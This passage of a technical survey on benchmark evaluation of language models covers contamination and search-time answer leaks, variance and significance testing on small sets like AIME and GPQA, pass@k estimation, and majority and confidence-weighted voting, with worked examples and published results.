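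The GPQA result isn't evidence that the models had never seen the benchmark. A program can't compute the answers to most of these questions, so language models validated the variants' answers. If those reference answers lean towards what models tend to say, they would raise the variant scores and could hide a drop. Rewriting may also remove flaws in the questions. On GSM8K, the share of questions that both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed fell from 2.12% to 0.76% after rewriting. Cheng and colleagues report the GPQA result separately and do not use it as a test of familiarity.

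Rewriting has a more general limit, because exposure to some questions can help a model answer others it has not seen. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but not on a related benchmark. When they used the rate of duplication they estimated for real training data, about four items in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. In the much smaller models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained, by contrast, gains on MATH disappeared when the wording or the numbers changed. Rewriting detects that kind of memorisation, but it misses contamination that has taught a model how to handle a benchmark's typical questions, because the model will do equally well on the variants.

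### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can find a benchmark's answers even if its training data contained none of them. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity and recorded every source they retrieved. When answering Humanity's Last Exam, all three retrieved copies of the benchmark with answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, on about 3.4% of the questions. Sometimes an agent replaced its own answer with the one it had found.

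Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, these leaks added only about half a point to the total score. But other sites also hold copies. When Han and colleagues allowed only pages from before the benchmark's release, HLE scores also fell, most clearly for the Deep Research agent. The agents may have lost access to other leaked copies or to useful newer pages.

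On GPQA, the Perplexity agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face in 1.9–4.2% of attempts, and their overall scores were nearly the same with or without search. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the Perplexity figures may not apply to them.

Han and colleagues detected leaks by matching text in web addresses, which misses copies on unexpected sites and can flag pages that don't show the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of leak, each with its own check. An address pattern flags search results that point to a benchmark or question bank. Long stretches of text shared with the question show that the agent opened a page containing it. A language model then judges whether the page also gives the answer. On one medical set, the model found 83.3%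 of the answer leaks that people had identified, with no false alarms.

Wang and colleagues report that leaks raised scores by up to 4% on biology and chemistry questions from HLE, but this probably overestimates the effect of copied answers. Their main agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on those with no suspicious web address in the search results. It opened a page with the answer for only three questions, which can account for at most two points of the four-point difference. It also scored 27.3% on the 66 questions where a suspicious address appeared but the checks found neither the question nor the answer on any page it opened. The groups of questions therefore probably differed in difficulty. Leaks were much more common on older medical sets, affecting nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA.

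### What each defence costs

Evaluators who use new contests can publish everything, including the questions, answers and responses. But a contest may have only 30 questions, and it prevents contamination only for models whose training finished before it took place. To test later models, researchers have to wait for the next contest.

Private sets can be larger and last longer, but outsiders can't check the questions or the reference answers. Some developers may also have access that others lack, as OpenAI did with part of FrontierMath. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so the questions stay private only as long as the developer doesn't keep and use them.

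Rewritten questions can be public and almost unlimited in number. VeRA cost about $11 per AIME problem, after which a program can produce more versions for almost nothing. The main drawback is validity, because a variant may not be as difficult as the original. A thousand versions of the 30 AIME problems also test only 30 ideas. The method works best for questions whose answers a program can compute.

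Blocking websites keeps the whole question set but can't block every copy of the questions. Stricter filters also remove legitimate sources, which makes the test a weaker measure of how well an agent searches the real web. The date filter that Han and colleagues used depends on page metadata, which is sometimes missing. Wang and colleagues recommend running agents in an isolated environment and publishing their search records, so that others can look for leaks the filters missed.

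### What exposure does to comparisons of methods

Contamination can distort a comparison between two test-time methods even when both use the same model and therefore start with the same memorised answers. If the model has fully memorised some questions, no method can improve on them. Suppose it has memorised six of 30 questions and has a 50% chance on each of the others, for an expected score of 60%. A method that raises the 50% to 75% brings the expected score to 80%, so the measured gain is 20 points instead of 25. Several studies have measured higher baselines on exposed questions, but none of them directly measured the smaller gain, which is inferred from this arithmetic.

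Partial memorisation can have the opposite effect on majority voting. Suppose a model has memorised a 400-token solution and has a 99.5% chance of staying on it at each token. It will recite the whole solution in 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its attempts. In the rest it gives scattered wrong answers, none of them more than 1% of the time. A vote over 64 attempts will almost always choose the memorised answer, so voting will appear to raise accuracy from 13% to nearly 100% on a problem that the model can't solve.

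Schaeffer and colleagues measured part of this process by raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1. Scores fell by a factor of about two in models trained on few copies of MATH, but by a factor of up to 40 in models trained on many. Longer solutions broke down more often. Random sampling can therefore interrupt recall, as the example assumes. Voting may then restore the memorised answer, but this is an inference, and it would not happen if recall broke down completely. The models tested were also very small, and reasoning models, which write long working of their own, may behave differently.

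In direct measurements, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. The explanation that they bring out memorised answers is an inference, though the completion tests support it. Han and colleagues measured the advantage search gains from contamination by blocking the source, so a comparison between a method that can search and one that can't should include a run that blocks known copies of the benchmark.

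Researchers can check for most of these distortions by repeating a comparison on a contest held after the model's release. If a method gains much more on AIME 2024 than on the newer contest, the difference may be due to memorised answers, but it may also be due to chance, because each set has only 30 questions.

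## Random variation in small question sets

Two scores on a 30-question contest can differ by several points even if the model and method are the same. Part of the variation is sampling noise, because a model can solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. The rest is question noise, because another contest of the same kind would have different questions. Averaging scores from repeated runs of the same contest reduces only the sampling noise.

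### The variance of a score

Suppose a contest's n questions are independent draws from a large pool of similar questions, and a model attempts each one k times. If its chance of solving question i is pᵢ, the share of correct attempts on that question has mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k, like the share of heads in k tosses of a biased coin. The chances pᵢ also vary from question to question. The law of total variance says that these two kinds of variation add up, so the result on a randomly drawn question has variance

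Var(pᵢ) + mean(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/k.

The score is the average of n such results, which divides the variance by n:

Var(score) = Var(pᵢ)/n + mean(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/(nk).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance the same way. The term with Var(pᵢ) is question noise, and the term with k is sampling noise.

A model that always solves 15 of the 30 AIME questions and has a 60% chance on each of the others averages 80%. Every pᵢ is 0.2 away from that average, so Var(pᵢ) = 0.04. The mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is half of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.12. For a single run, the variance is 0.04/30 + 0.12/30 = 0.0053, so the standard error is 7.3 percentage points. The table gives the standard error for more runs.

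| Runs | For new questions of the same kind | For these 30 questions only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 64 | 3.7 | 0.8 |

After 64 runs, the evaluator knows very precisely how well the model does on these 30 questions. The uncertainty about its score on other questions has barely fallen since the tenth run, and more runs cannot bring it below 3.65 points, because the question noise does not depend on k.

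Which column applies depends on the claim. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where only those questions matter. A claim that a model is good at contest mathematics needs the wider margin. The formula may overstate that margin somewhat for AIME, because the contest's organisers mix easy and hard questions in every paper instead of drawing them at random.

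### MathArena's margin of error

Balunovic and colleagues treat each answer as an independent trial and compute the variance as p(1 − p)/N, where p is the model's accuracy and N is the total number of answers, four per question. For the model in the example, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2/120, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points and a 95% margin of ±7.2. MathArena's margin is therefore slightly too wide for accuracy on these 30 questions, where the correct margin is ±6.2, and too narrow for accuracy on new questions, where it is ±9.5.

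For any mix of questions, p(1 − p) equals Var(pᵢ), the variation between questions, plus the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variation between attempts at the same question. Dividing this total by the number of attempts, N, shrinks the variation between questions as if every attempt had been at a new question. Miller warns against pooling answers in this way. With four attempts at each question, the margin for new questions can be up to twice the published one. GPT-5's average of 91.25% over four contests has a published margin of ±2.4 points, but the margin could be as wide as ±4.8 if the model always solved some questions and never solved the rest.

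MathArena also checked its method by sampling 100 solutions per HMMT problem from each of four models and splitting them into groups of four, which gave 25 scores per model. Each model's scores were close together, which supports averaging four attempts. But all 25 scores came from the same 30 problems, so the check could not show how much scores would vary with a different set of problems.

The usual standard error formula also fails at very high scores. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that answers 30 out of 30 questions correctly in one run, although an exact binomial calculation puts the lower end of the 95% interval at 88%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested how often intervals based on the usual formula contain the true value and found them unreliable on small benchmarks.

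### Twenty seeds and five computers

In 2025 many papers reported that extra training had improved small reasoning models on AIME. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested whether such gains were larger than random variation would produce. They ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, a 40-question AMC set and MATH-500, using 20 random seeds. A seed is the number that starts the random draws, so changing it changes the set of answers.

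The study reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The upper figure is too high for AIME. Sampling noise on 30 fixed questions produces a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points, which occurs when the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The 15 points may be the gap between the best and worst runs. In the study's later results, which use ten seeds, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 range from 0 to 8.9 points. Most are between 3 and 7 points, so a typical run still varies by one or two questions.

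Hardware seemed to matter too. AIME 2024 scores varied across five computing clusters by up to 8 points for a 1.5B model and up to 6 points for a 7B model. Small differences in how processors round numbers can change a token and everything after it. However, if each cluster's score was an average of ten runs, as elsewhere in the study, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about four points between the highest and lowest scores. The real effect of hardware is probably smaller than 8 points.

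The team then retested the published training methods under the same conditions. The table shows the average percentage scores over ten runs for four models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (baseline) | 28.7 (4.8) | 22.3 (5.2) |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 (7.7) | 22.7 (5.6) |
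| STILL-3 | 34.7 (5.5) | 24.0 (6.4) |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 (4.3) | 27.0 (3.7) |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 (6.6) | 30.3 (4.3) |

The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for the Open-RS models did not replicate. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that the gains from recent methods all fall within the range of the baseline's runs, and they accept only DeepScaleR's improvement as robust across benchmarks.

A gain inside that range could easily be luck if a paper compares single runs. Averages of ten runs are more precise, because their standard errors are about a third of the standard deviations in the table. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is 2.6 times its standard error, so it is probably real for those 30 questions. On AIME 2025 the gain is only 1.7 points, which is well within random variation. The stronger objection to several of these methods is therefore that their gains did not carry over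 to a new contest.

### Temperature, prompts and token limits

Some differences between published scores come from sampling settings. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1, scores changed by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable scores. Varying top_p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, changed scores by up to 8 points.

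Changing the temperature can reverse a result. Li and colleagues tested on-policy self-distillation, a training method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that can see the solution. For Qwen3-1.7B at a temperature of 0.6, the training raised the average over four contests from 33.96% to 35.31%. At 1.0, it lowered the average from 38.12% to 36.67%. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 improved the untrained model's average about three times as much as training did at 0.6. With a different random seed at 0.6, the untrained model also scored 35.31%, the same as the trained model.

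Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove sampling noise. Suppose a model's chances pᵢ of answering correctly on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then Var(pᵢ) is 1/12 and the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 1/6, which add up to 1/4. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1 and Var(pᵢ) alone is 1/4. A single run is exactly as uncertain as before, but repeating the run no longer reduces the uncertainty.

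The prompt matters most for models trained to follow instructions. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, these models did best with a mathematics prompt in their own chat format and worse with the bare question, while some base models may do better without any format. The evaluation software can also affect scores. One 7B model scored 22.2% with one package and 17.7% with another, over three seeds, while a 1.5B model scored 26.6% with both.

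Low token limits reduce scores by cutting off long answers, and leaving out the unfinished answers doesn't reliably correct for this. When Nordfors limited responses on GPQA Diamond to 2,048 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 81.8% of its readable answers right. With a higher limit, it answered 37 of the questions that had previously produced unreadable answers and got 59% of them right, so the short limit had removed mostly harder questions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two figures were almost equal, at 86.3% and 86.7%.

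Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature and top_p for each model. To avoid selecting lucky runs, researchers need separate questions for this.

### Comparing two methods on the same questions

An unusually hard contest lowers the scores of both methods, so much of the question noise cancels when researchers compare them question by question. The variance of the difference between scores A and B is

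Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

and the covariance is large when both methods find the same questions hard. Two test-time methods on one model are a particularly favourable case.

The model described earlier averages 80% on AIME. If a method raises its chance of answering each uncertain question correctly from 60% to 70%, its average score rises by five points. With 64 runs of each method, the standard error of that gain is 4.7 points if researchers treat the scores as unrelated and 1.4 points if they pair the results by question. With one run of each, pairing only reduces the standard error from 9.8 to 8.7 points, because most of it comes from random variation between runs.

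Wang found a similar pattern in real results from many pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a difference of about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang's rule of thumb for a paired comparison with one attempt per question is that the standard error of the difference roughly equals that of a single score. On a 30-question contest with scores around 80%, a gain would therefore have to be about 14 points to be significant.

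With one answer per question from each method, a researcher can test the difference by hand. Suppose the old method solves 20 of 30 questions and the new one solves 26. The same totals can arise in different ways:

| Questions solved by | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 20 | 17 |
| Only the new method | 6 | 9 |
| Only the old method | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 4 | 1 |

The exact sign test uses only the questions on which one method succeeded and the other failed. If the methods were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss. In case A, the new method wins all six. The chance that six tosses all land the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%, so the gain is significant at the 5% level. In case B, it wins nine of 12. The chance of nine or more heads in 12 tosses is 299/4,096, and doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result the other way gives 14.6%. The gain is 20 points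 in both cases, but only case A is good evidence that the new method is better. No smaller gain on 30 questions can be significant at the 5% level, since even five wins and no losses give 6.3%.

If each method attempts a question several times, the researcher should average those attempts before analysing the 30 per-question differences, because the attempts are not separate wins and losses. The analysis can use a paired permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two methods' results on randomly chosen questions and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Balunovic and colleagues use such a test to put intervals on their rankings. GPT-5 has the highest average, and its interval runs from first to fourth.

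### How many questions a three-point gain requires

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/k + σ_B²/k) / δ².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the two methods, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the means of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for methods A and B.

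The table applies the formula to a gain of three points. The column for different models uses Miller's illustrative values, ω² = 1/9 and σ² = 1/6. The column for two methods on one model uses σ² = 0.12 from the AIME example and ω² = 0.01, based on an assumed standard deviation of 10 points in the gain across questions.

| Attempts per question | Questions needed, different models | Questions needed, same model |
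|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,880 | 2,180 |
| 8 | 1,330 | 350 |
| 64 | 1,010 | 120 |
| Unlimited | 970 | 90 |

A single AIME is too small in every case. With 64 attempts at each question, the 130 questions in MathArena's four contests from 2025 would be just enough to compare two methods on one model, provided the gain is fairly even across questions. If a method helps on some questions and hurts on others, its gain might have a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, and the comparison would then need about 350 questions even with unlimited attempts at each. Miller calculates that on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. When scores are already near the maximum, there may be fewer than three points left to gain.

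### Developers' own GPQA scores

The same reasoning can help us judge whether developers exaggerate their results. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with scores from its own runs for eight models, choosing the best model from each developer among those Epoch AI had results for. Scores are in per cent.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
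| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. It also found no sign that developers had presented majority-vote results as ordinary scores.

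However, the test could not have detected gaps smaller than about four to six points. The standard errors appear to include variation from the choice of questions, which is irrelevant here because both sides used the same 198 questions. Excluding Mistral's score, which comes from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed, six of the seven scores that developers published are higher than Epoch AI's. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.125, so this could be chance, but the data are also compatible with published scores that are about one point too high on average. The comparison makes large exaggerations unlikely for these models, but it leaves out the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which the two scores differed by ten points.

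### What has changed since 2025

The papers that Hochlehnert and colleagues examined used from one to 64 attempts per question on AIME 2024. The team recommended running small sets at least ten times and reporting the standard deviation and full evaluation settings. Li and colleagues come close to this in recent work. They average eight attempts per question over four contests and repeat their main comparisons with three seeds, though they report some other comparisons without a significance test.

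A few papers now separate the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise between runs. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions, reports a standard error of 0.15 on its scoring scale from the choice of questions alone and 0.17 with variation between runs included. It places GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance. After allowing for variation in questions, runs and human participants, it concludes with 95% confidence only that the model is at the 86th percentile or higher.

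*evalci* (2026) is a Python library that estimates how many questions are needed, accounts for repeated attempts and corrects for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, a researcher who tests a useless method in 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. Holm's procedure, one of the library's options, would require the smallest of the 20 p-values to be below 0.25% before any result counted as significant.

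Many published margins of error are still too narrow. Wang points out that the confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of command-line tasks, are based only on variation between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Solomon Messing which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. If so, a published margin of two points should be between 3.3 and 5 points.

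## Testing methods that draw several answers

An evaluator who has 64 attempts at each question can average their scores to estimate pass@1 more precisely, or use the attempts to choose one answer to submit. Choosing is a test-time method, and it can produce a much higher score from the same responses.

### One set of attempts, several scores

Suppose a model attempts an AIME question seven times. A program gives each attempt a confidence score between 0 and 1, based on the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in that attempt.

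| Answer | Votes | Confidence of each attempt | Total confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 1.50 |
| 84 | 2 | 0.85, 0.80 | 1.65 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 301 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A majority vote submits 70, the most common answer among the attempts. The winning answer doesn't need more than half of the votes. A confidence-weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer and submits 84, which has the highest total. Best-of-N submits 12, the answer from the attempt with the highest score. The scores for best-of-N can also come from a separate scoring model, or from the same model acting as a judge.

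pass@7 does not choose an answer. It counts the question as solved if any of the seven attempts is correct. If the reference answer is 84, the question adds 2/7, or 29%, to mean@7. It counts as solved under the weighted vote and pass@7, and as failed under the majority vote and best-of-N.

### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each question and check whether any is correct. This gives a noisy result, because each question contributes only a yes or a no. A better way is to make n attempts, with n larger than k, and calculate the probability that a random selection of k of them includes a correct one.

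If c of the n attempts are correct, n − c are wrong. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) of these contain only wrong attempts. The estimate for the question is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and the benchmark score is the average over all questions. If fewer than k attempts are wrong, every selection includes a correct one and the estimate is 1. With k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the ordinary share of correct attempts.

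For example, suppose three out of ten attempts are correct and k is 4. Of the 210 ways to choose four attempts, 35 contain only wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 35/210, or 83%. This counting formula is unbiased because a random four of the ten attempts are statistically the same as four new ones. Using the observed success rate of 30% to compute 1 − 0.7⁴ instead gives 76%. That method's estimates are too low on average, because chance errors in the observed rate don't cancel out when the formula raises the failure rate to a power.

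pass@k can show whether a model fails a question every time or only sometimes. GPT-5 missed the hardest AIME questions only some of the time, whereas in Epoch AI's tests Gemini's Deep Think failed two problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in all ten attempts at each. Even that doesn't prove that it could never solve them. A model with a 10% chance of success fails ten times in a row 35% of the time.

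### Coverage and selection

pass@k is also called coverage, because it measures how often the set of attempts contains a correct answer. A method that submits one of those answers can be right only if a correct one is there and the method chooses it. Therefore

final accuracy = coverage × the chance of choosing a correct answer when there is one.

If coverage is 90% and the method picks a correct answer for 80% of the covered problems, its accuracy is 72%. More attempts might raise coverage to 95%, but they also add wrong answers. If the chance of choosing correctly then fell to 75%, accuracy would drop to about 71%.

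OpenAI's results for a version of o1 with extra programming training separate the model's ability to produce a correct answer from its ability to select one. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points when a selection procedure chose the submissions. OpenAI calculated that random choices would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 points without selection, because the contest's own tests identified the correct programs. AIME accepts only one answer, so a model gets little benefit from finding the right answer in many attempts if it can't recognise it.

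### When the most common answer is wrong

A majority vote picks the model's most common answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time and each of 12 wrong answers 5% of the time. In 64 attempts, the correct answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong one gets about three, so the vote is almost always right even though most of the attempts are wrong.

Now suppose the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and scattered answers otherwise. This could happen if the question contains a trap that the model often falls into. A vote over 64 attempts is then right only about 33% of the time, and over 1,000 attempts about 4%. Coverage is almost 100% in both examples, so the failure in the second comes entirely from selection.

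As the number of attempts grows, a vote almost always selects the answer the model is most likely to give, so the score approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct. Further attempts then barely change the score, although coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt, may still be rising.

### How guessing affects coverage

Guessing inflates coverage far more on multiple-choice questions than on AIME. A model that guesses at random among four options has a pass@4 of 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, and a pass@16 of 99%. On AIME, where the answer can be any of 1,000 integers, the same guessing gives a pass@4 of 0.4% and a pass@16 of 1.6%. (Real guesses favour some answers, so actual figures will differ somewhat.)

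With 16 attempts at each four-option question, a model that guesses at random would have 99% coverage, but a majority vote among its guesses would still be right only 25% of the time. The model cannot solve the questions, but a researcher might conclude from this gap that it can and only needs a better way to choose among its answers. A high pass@16 on GPQA is therefore weak evidence of ability, while on AIME it usually means that the model can sometimes solve the problems.

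### The 64-sample scores on AIME 2024

Voting became prominent through two reasoning models. OpenAI published voted scores with o1 in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared OpenAI's models with R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. These are their scores on AIME 2024, in per cent:

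| Model | pass@1 | Majority vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 80.0 |
| R1-Zero | 71.0 | 86.7 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 |

On single attempts, o1 leads R1-Zero by 3.4 points, but with voting R1-Zero leads by 3.4 points, or one question out of 30. Comparing R1-Zero's voted score of 86.7% with o1's pass@1 would give R1-Zero a lead of more than 12 points, which neither like-for-like comparison supports. The 86.7% belongs to R1-Zero, not to the better-known DeepSeek-R1, whose reported 79.8% is a pass@1.

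A later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* gives R1-Zero a pass@1 of 77.9% but leaves the voted score at 86.7%. It also plots a vote over 16 attempts instead of 64. With the revised pass@1, R1-Zero is ahead of o1 on single attempts too, and voting adds nine percentage points instead of 16.

OpenAI reported 93% for o1 when a scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts, ten points higher than with a vote over 64 attempts. The gain can't be attributed to the scoring function alone, because the number of attempts also changed. A vote over the same 1,000 attempts would have separated the two effects.

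### Voted scores next to single-attempt scores

In February 2025, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025. The post stated that this score came from a vote over 64 samples, but people compared it with scores from single attempts. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025), Grok 3's pass@1 was 77.3%, and an OpenAI employee noted that the comparison was with o3-mini's score of 86.6% on MathArena, which uses no voting. Grok 3's 64-sample score was about seven points higher than o3-mini's score, and its pass@1 was about nine points lower.

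The mixed comparison gives one model 64 attempts per question and the other only one. It doesn't show how o3-mini would have done with a vote, and it may mislead users, who normally receive a single response. Voting also changed the order of xAI's own models. Grok 3 mini had the higher pass@1 (82%) but the lower voted score (90.8%).

### How much voting adds

*Seer Self-Consistency* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much several small models gain in accuracy from majority voting. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for a single attempt and then for a majority vote.

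| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.7 → 74.4 | 38.8 → 58.6 | 44.7 → 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.3 → 68.8 | 27.8 → 44.3 | 46.2 → 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, long reasoning on | 60.9 → 71.4 | 51.0 → 65.3 | 59.2 → 63.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, long reasoning off | 23.0 → 39.1 | 18.7 → 22.6 | 48.7 → 57.6 |

Voting added 10 to 30 points on AIME 2024 but only 3 to 9 on GPQA Diamond. The four-option format doesn't fully explain the smaller gain, because if a model's errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, a large enough vote would select the correct answer on every question where the model had more than a 25% chance of being right. The small gains suggest that on many GPQA questions the model's errors concentrate on one wrong option.

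Some of the AIME gains may have other causes. Ji and colleagues limited responses to 16,384 tokens, which probably cut off some attempts before they reached an answer. Unfinished attempts lower the single-attempt score but may have little effect on the voted score. DeepSeek-AI reported a single-attempt score of 55.5% on AIME 2024 for the 7B model, almost six points higher than in the table. Three of the four gains are larger on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. This could be because voting restored partly memorised answers, but the 2025 exam was also harder for these models. Ji and colleagues also set the number of votes separately for each model and benchmark, at the point where accuracy levelled off, which may make the voted scores slightly too high.

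Voting can use a different number of attempts for each question. In Ji and colleagues' method, the model first gives several quick answers without reasoning. If nearly all of them agree, the model makes only one full attempt. It makes half the usual number if they disagree somewhat, and the usual number if they disagree more. For the 7B model on MATH-500, this reduced the average tokens per question from 29,800 to 17,700 and accuracy from 93.9% to 93.0%. On AIME 2024 it saved only 8% of the tokens, because few questions were easy enough for the model to skip the vote.

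### A small test on GPQA

*GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, H S and Krishnan, 2026) compared a single answer from Qwen3.5-9B with majority voting, best-of-N, one round of revision, and a method in which the model argues for each option in turn, using small sets of GPQA Diamond questions. The single answer used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

With 20 questions, the noise was about ten points in either direction. Greedy decoding alone scored from 55% to 65% in identical runs, so Shekar and colleagues declined to name a winner. They then planned a larger test in advance and ran it with 40 questions. Best-of-N scored 55.0% and the single answer 52.5%, a difference of one question, and best-of-N used 6.4 times as many tokens.

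They concluded that no method reliably beat a single answer for this model, and that voting and revision could turn correct answers into wrong ones. Their test makes a large benefit unlikely, but 40 questions are too few to detect gains of three to five points, which is roughly what Ji and colleagues found on GPQA for three of their four configurations. Shekar and colleagues tested a different model on 500 MATH problems and found that a five-sample vote raised accuracy from 66.6% to 70.0%, a gain of 3.4 points (95% interval 0.6 to 6.2).

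### Weighting votes by confidence

If correct attempts tend to have higher confidence scores than wrong ones, weighting votes by confidence should improve the result. *Compare to Correct* tested several rules for choosing an answer from 32 attempts per question. The table shows its results, in per cent, for Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning switched on. DeepConf is one of several ways to calculate confidence from token probabilities.

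| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N by perplexity | 36.0 | 34.0 | 23.0 | 39.9 |
| Best-of-N by DeepConf | 62.0 | 42.7 | 28.3 | 42.9 |
| Majority vote | 69.5 | 47.3 | 27.0 | 44.4 |
| Vote weighted by DeepConf | 70.0 | 48.3 | 27.0 | 44.2 |
| Majority vote with pairwise comparison | 75.0 | 51.3 | 30.0 | 46.7 |

Weighting the votes by confidence made almost no difference. The largest change, one percentage point on AIME 2025, is less than a third of a question. Best-of-N was much worse than voting on AIME 2024, especially when it used perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text was under the model that wrote it. Best-of-N can select a mistake from a single confident attempt, but that mistake would win a vote only if it appeared in several attempts.

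The last row of the table is the paper's own method, which compares the confidence of attempts that gave different answers. In the seven-attempt example, both attempts that gave 84 have higher confidence than all three that gave 70, so 84 gets +1 in that comparison and 70 gets −1. Each answer's comparisons are averaged, with more weight on rivals that have more votes. The average is 0.6 for 84 and −0.5 for 70. The method then multiplies an answer's votes by e raised to its average:

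- 70: 3 × e^(−0.5) = 1.8
- 84: 2 × e^(0.6) = 3.6
- 12: 1 × e^(1) = 2.7
- 301: 1 × e^(−1) = 0.4

The winning answer is 84. It also won an ordinary weighted vote, but only narrowly. The comparison uses only the order of the confidence scores, so it has a strong effect even when the scores are close together, as they may be in practice.

Across 33 combinations of models and benchmarks, the method scored about two points higher on average than the unmodified votes. Its 5.5-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to fewer than two questions. In 70–92% of the voting errors where at least one attempt was correct, the correct attempts tended to have higher confidence than the wrong ones that outvoted them. Confidence therefore contains useful information, although simple weighting makes little use of it.

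### Varied prompts in the AIMO 3 contest

Another way to improve a vote is to make the attempts more varied, so that they don't all fail for the same reason. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize (AIMO 3), where Nitarach's system had five hours to solve 50 olympiad-level problems on a single graphics processor.

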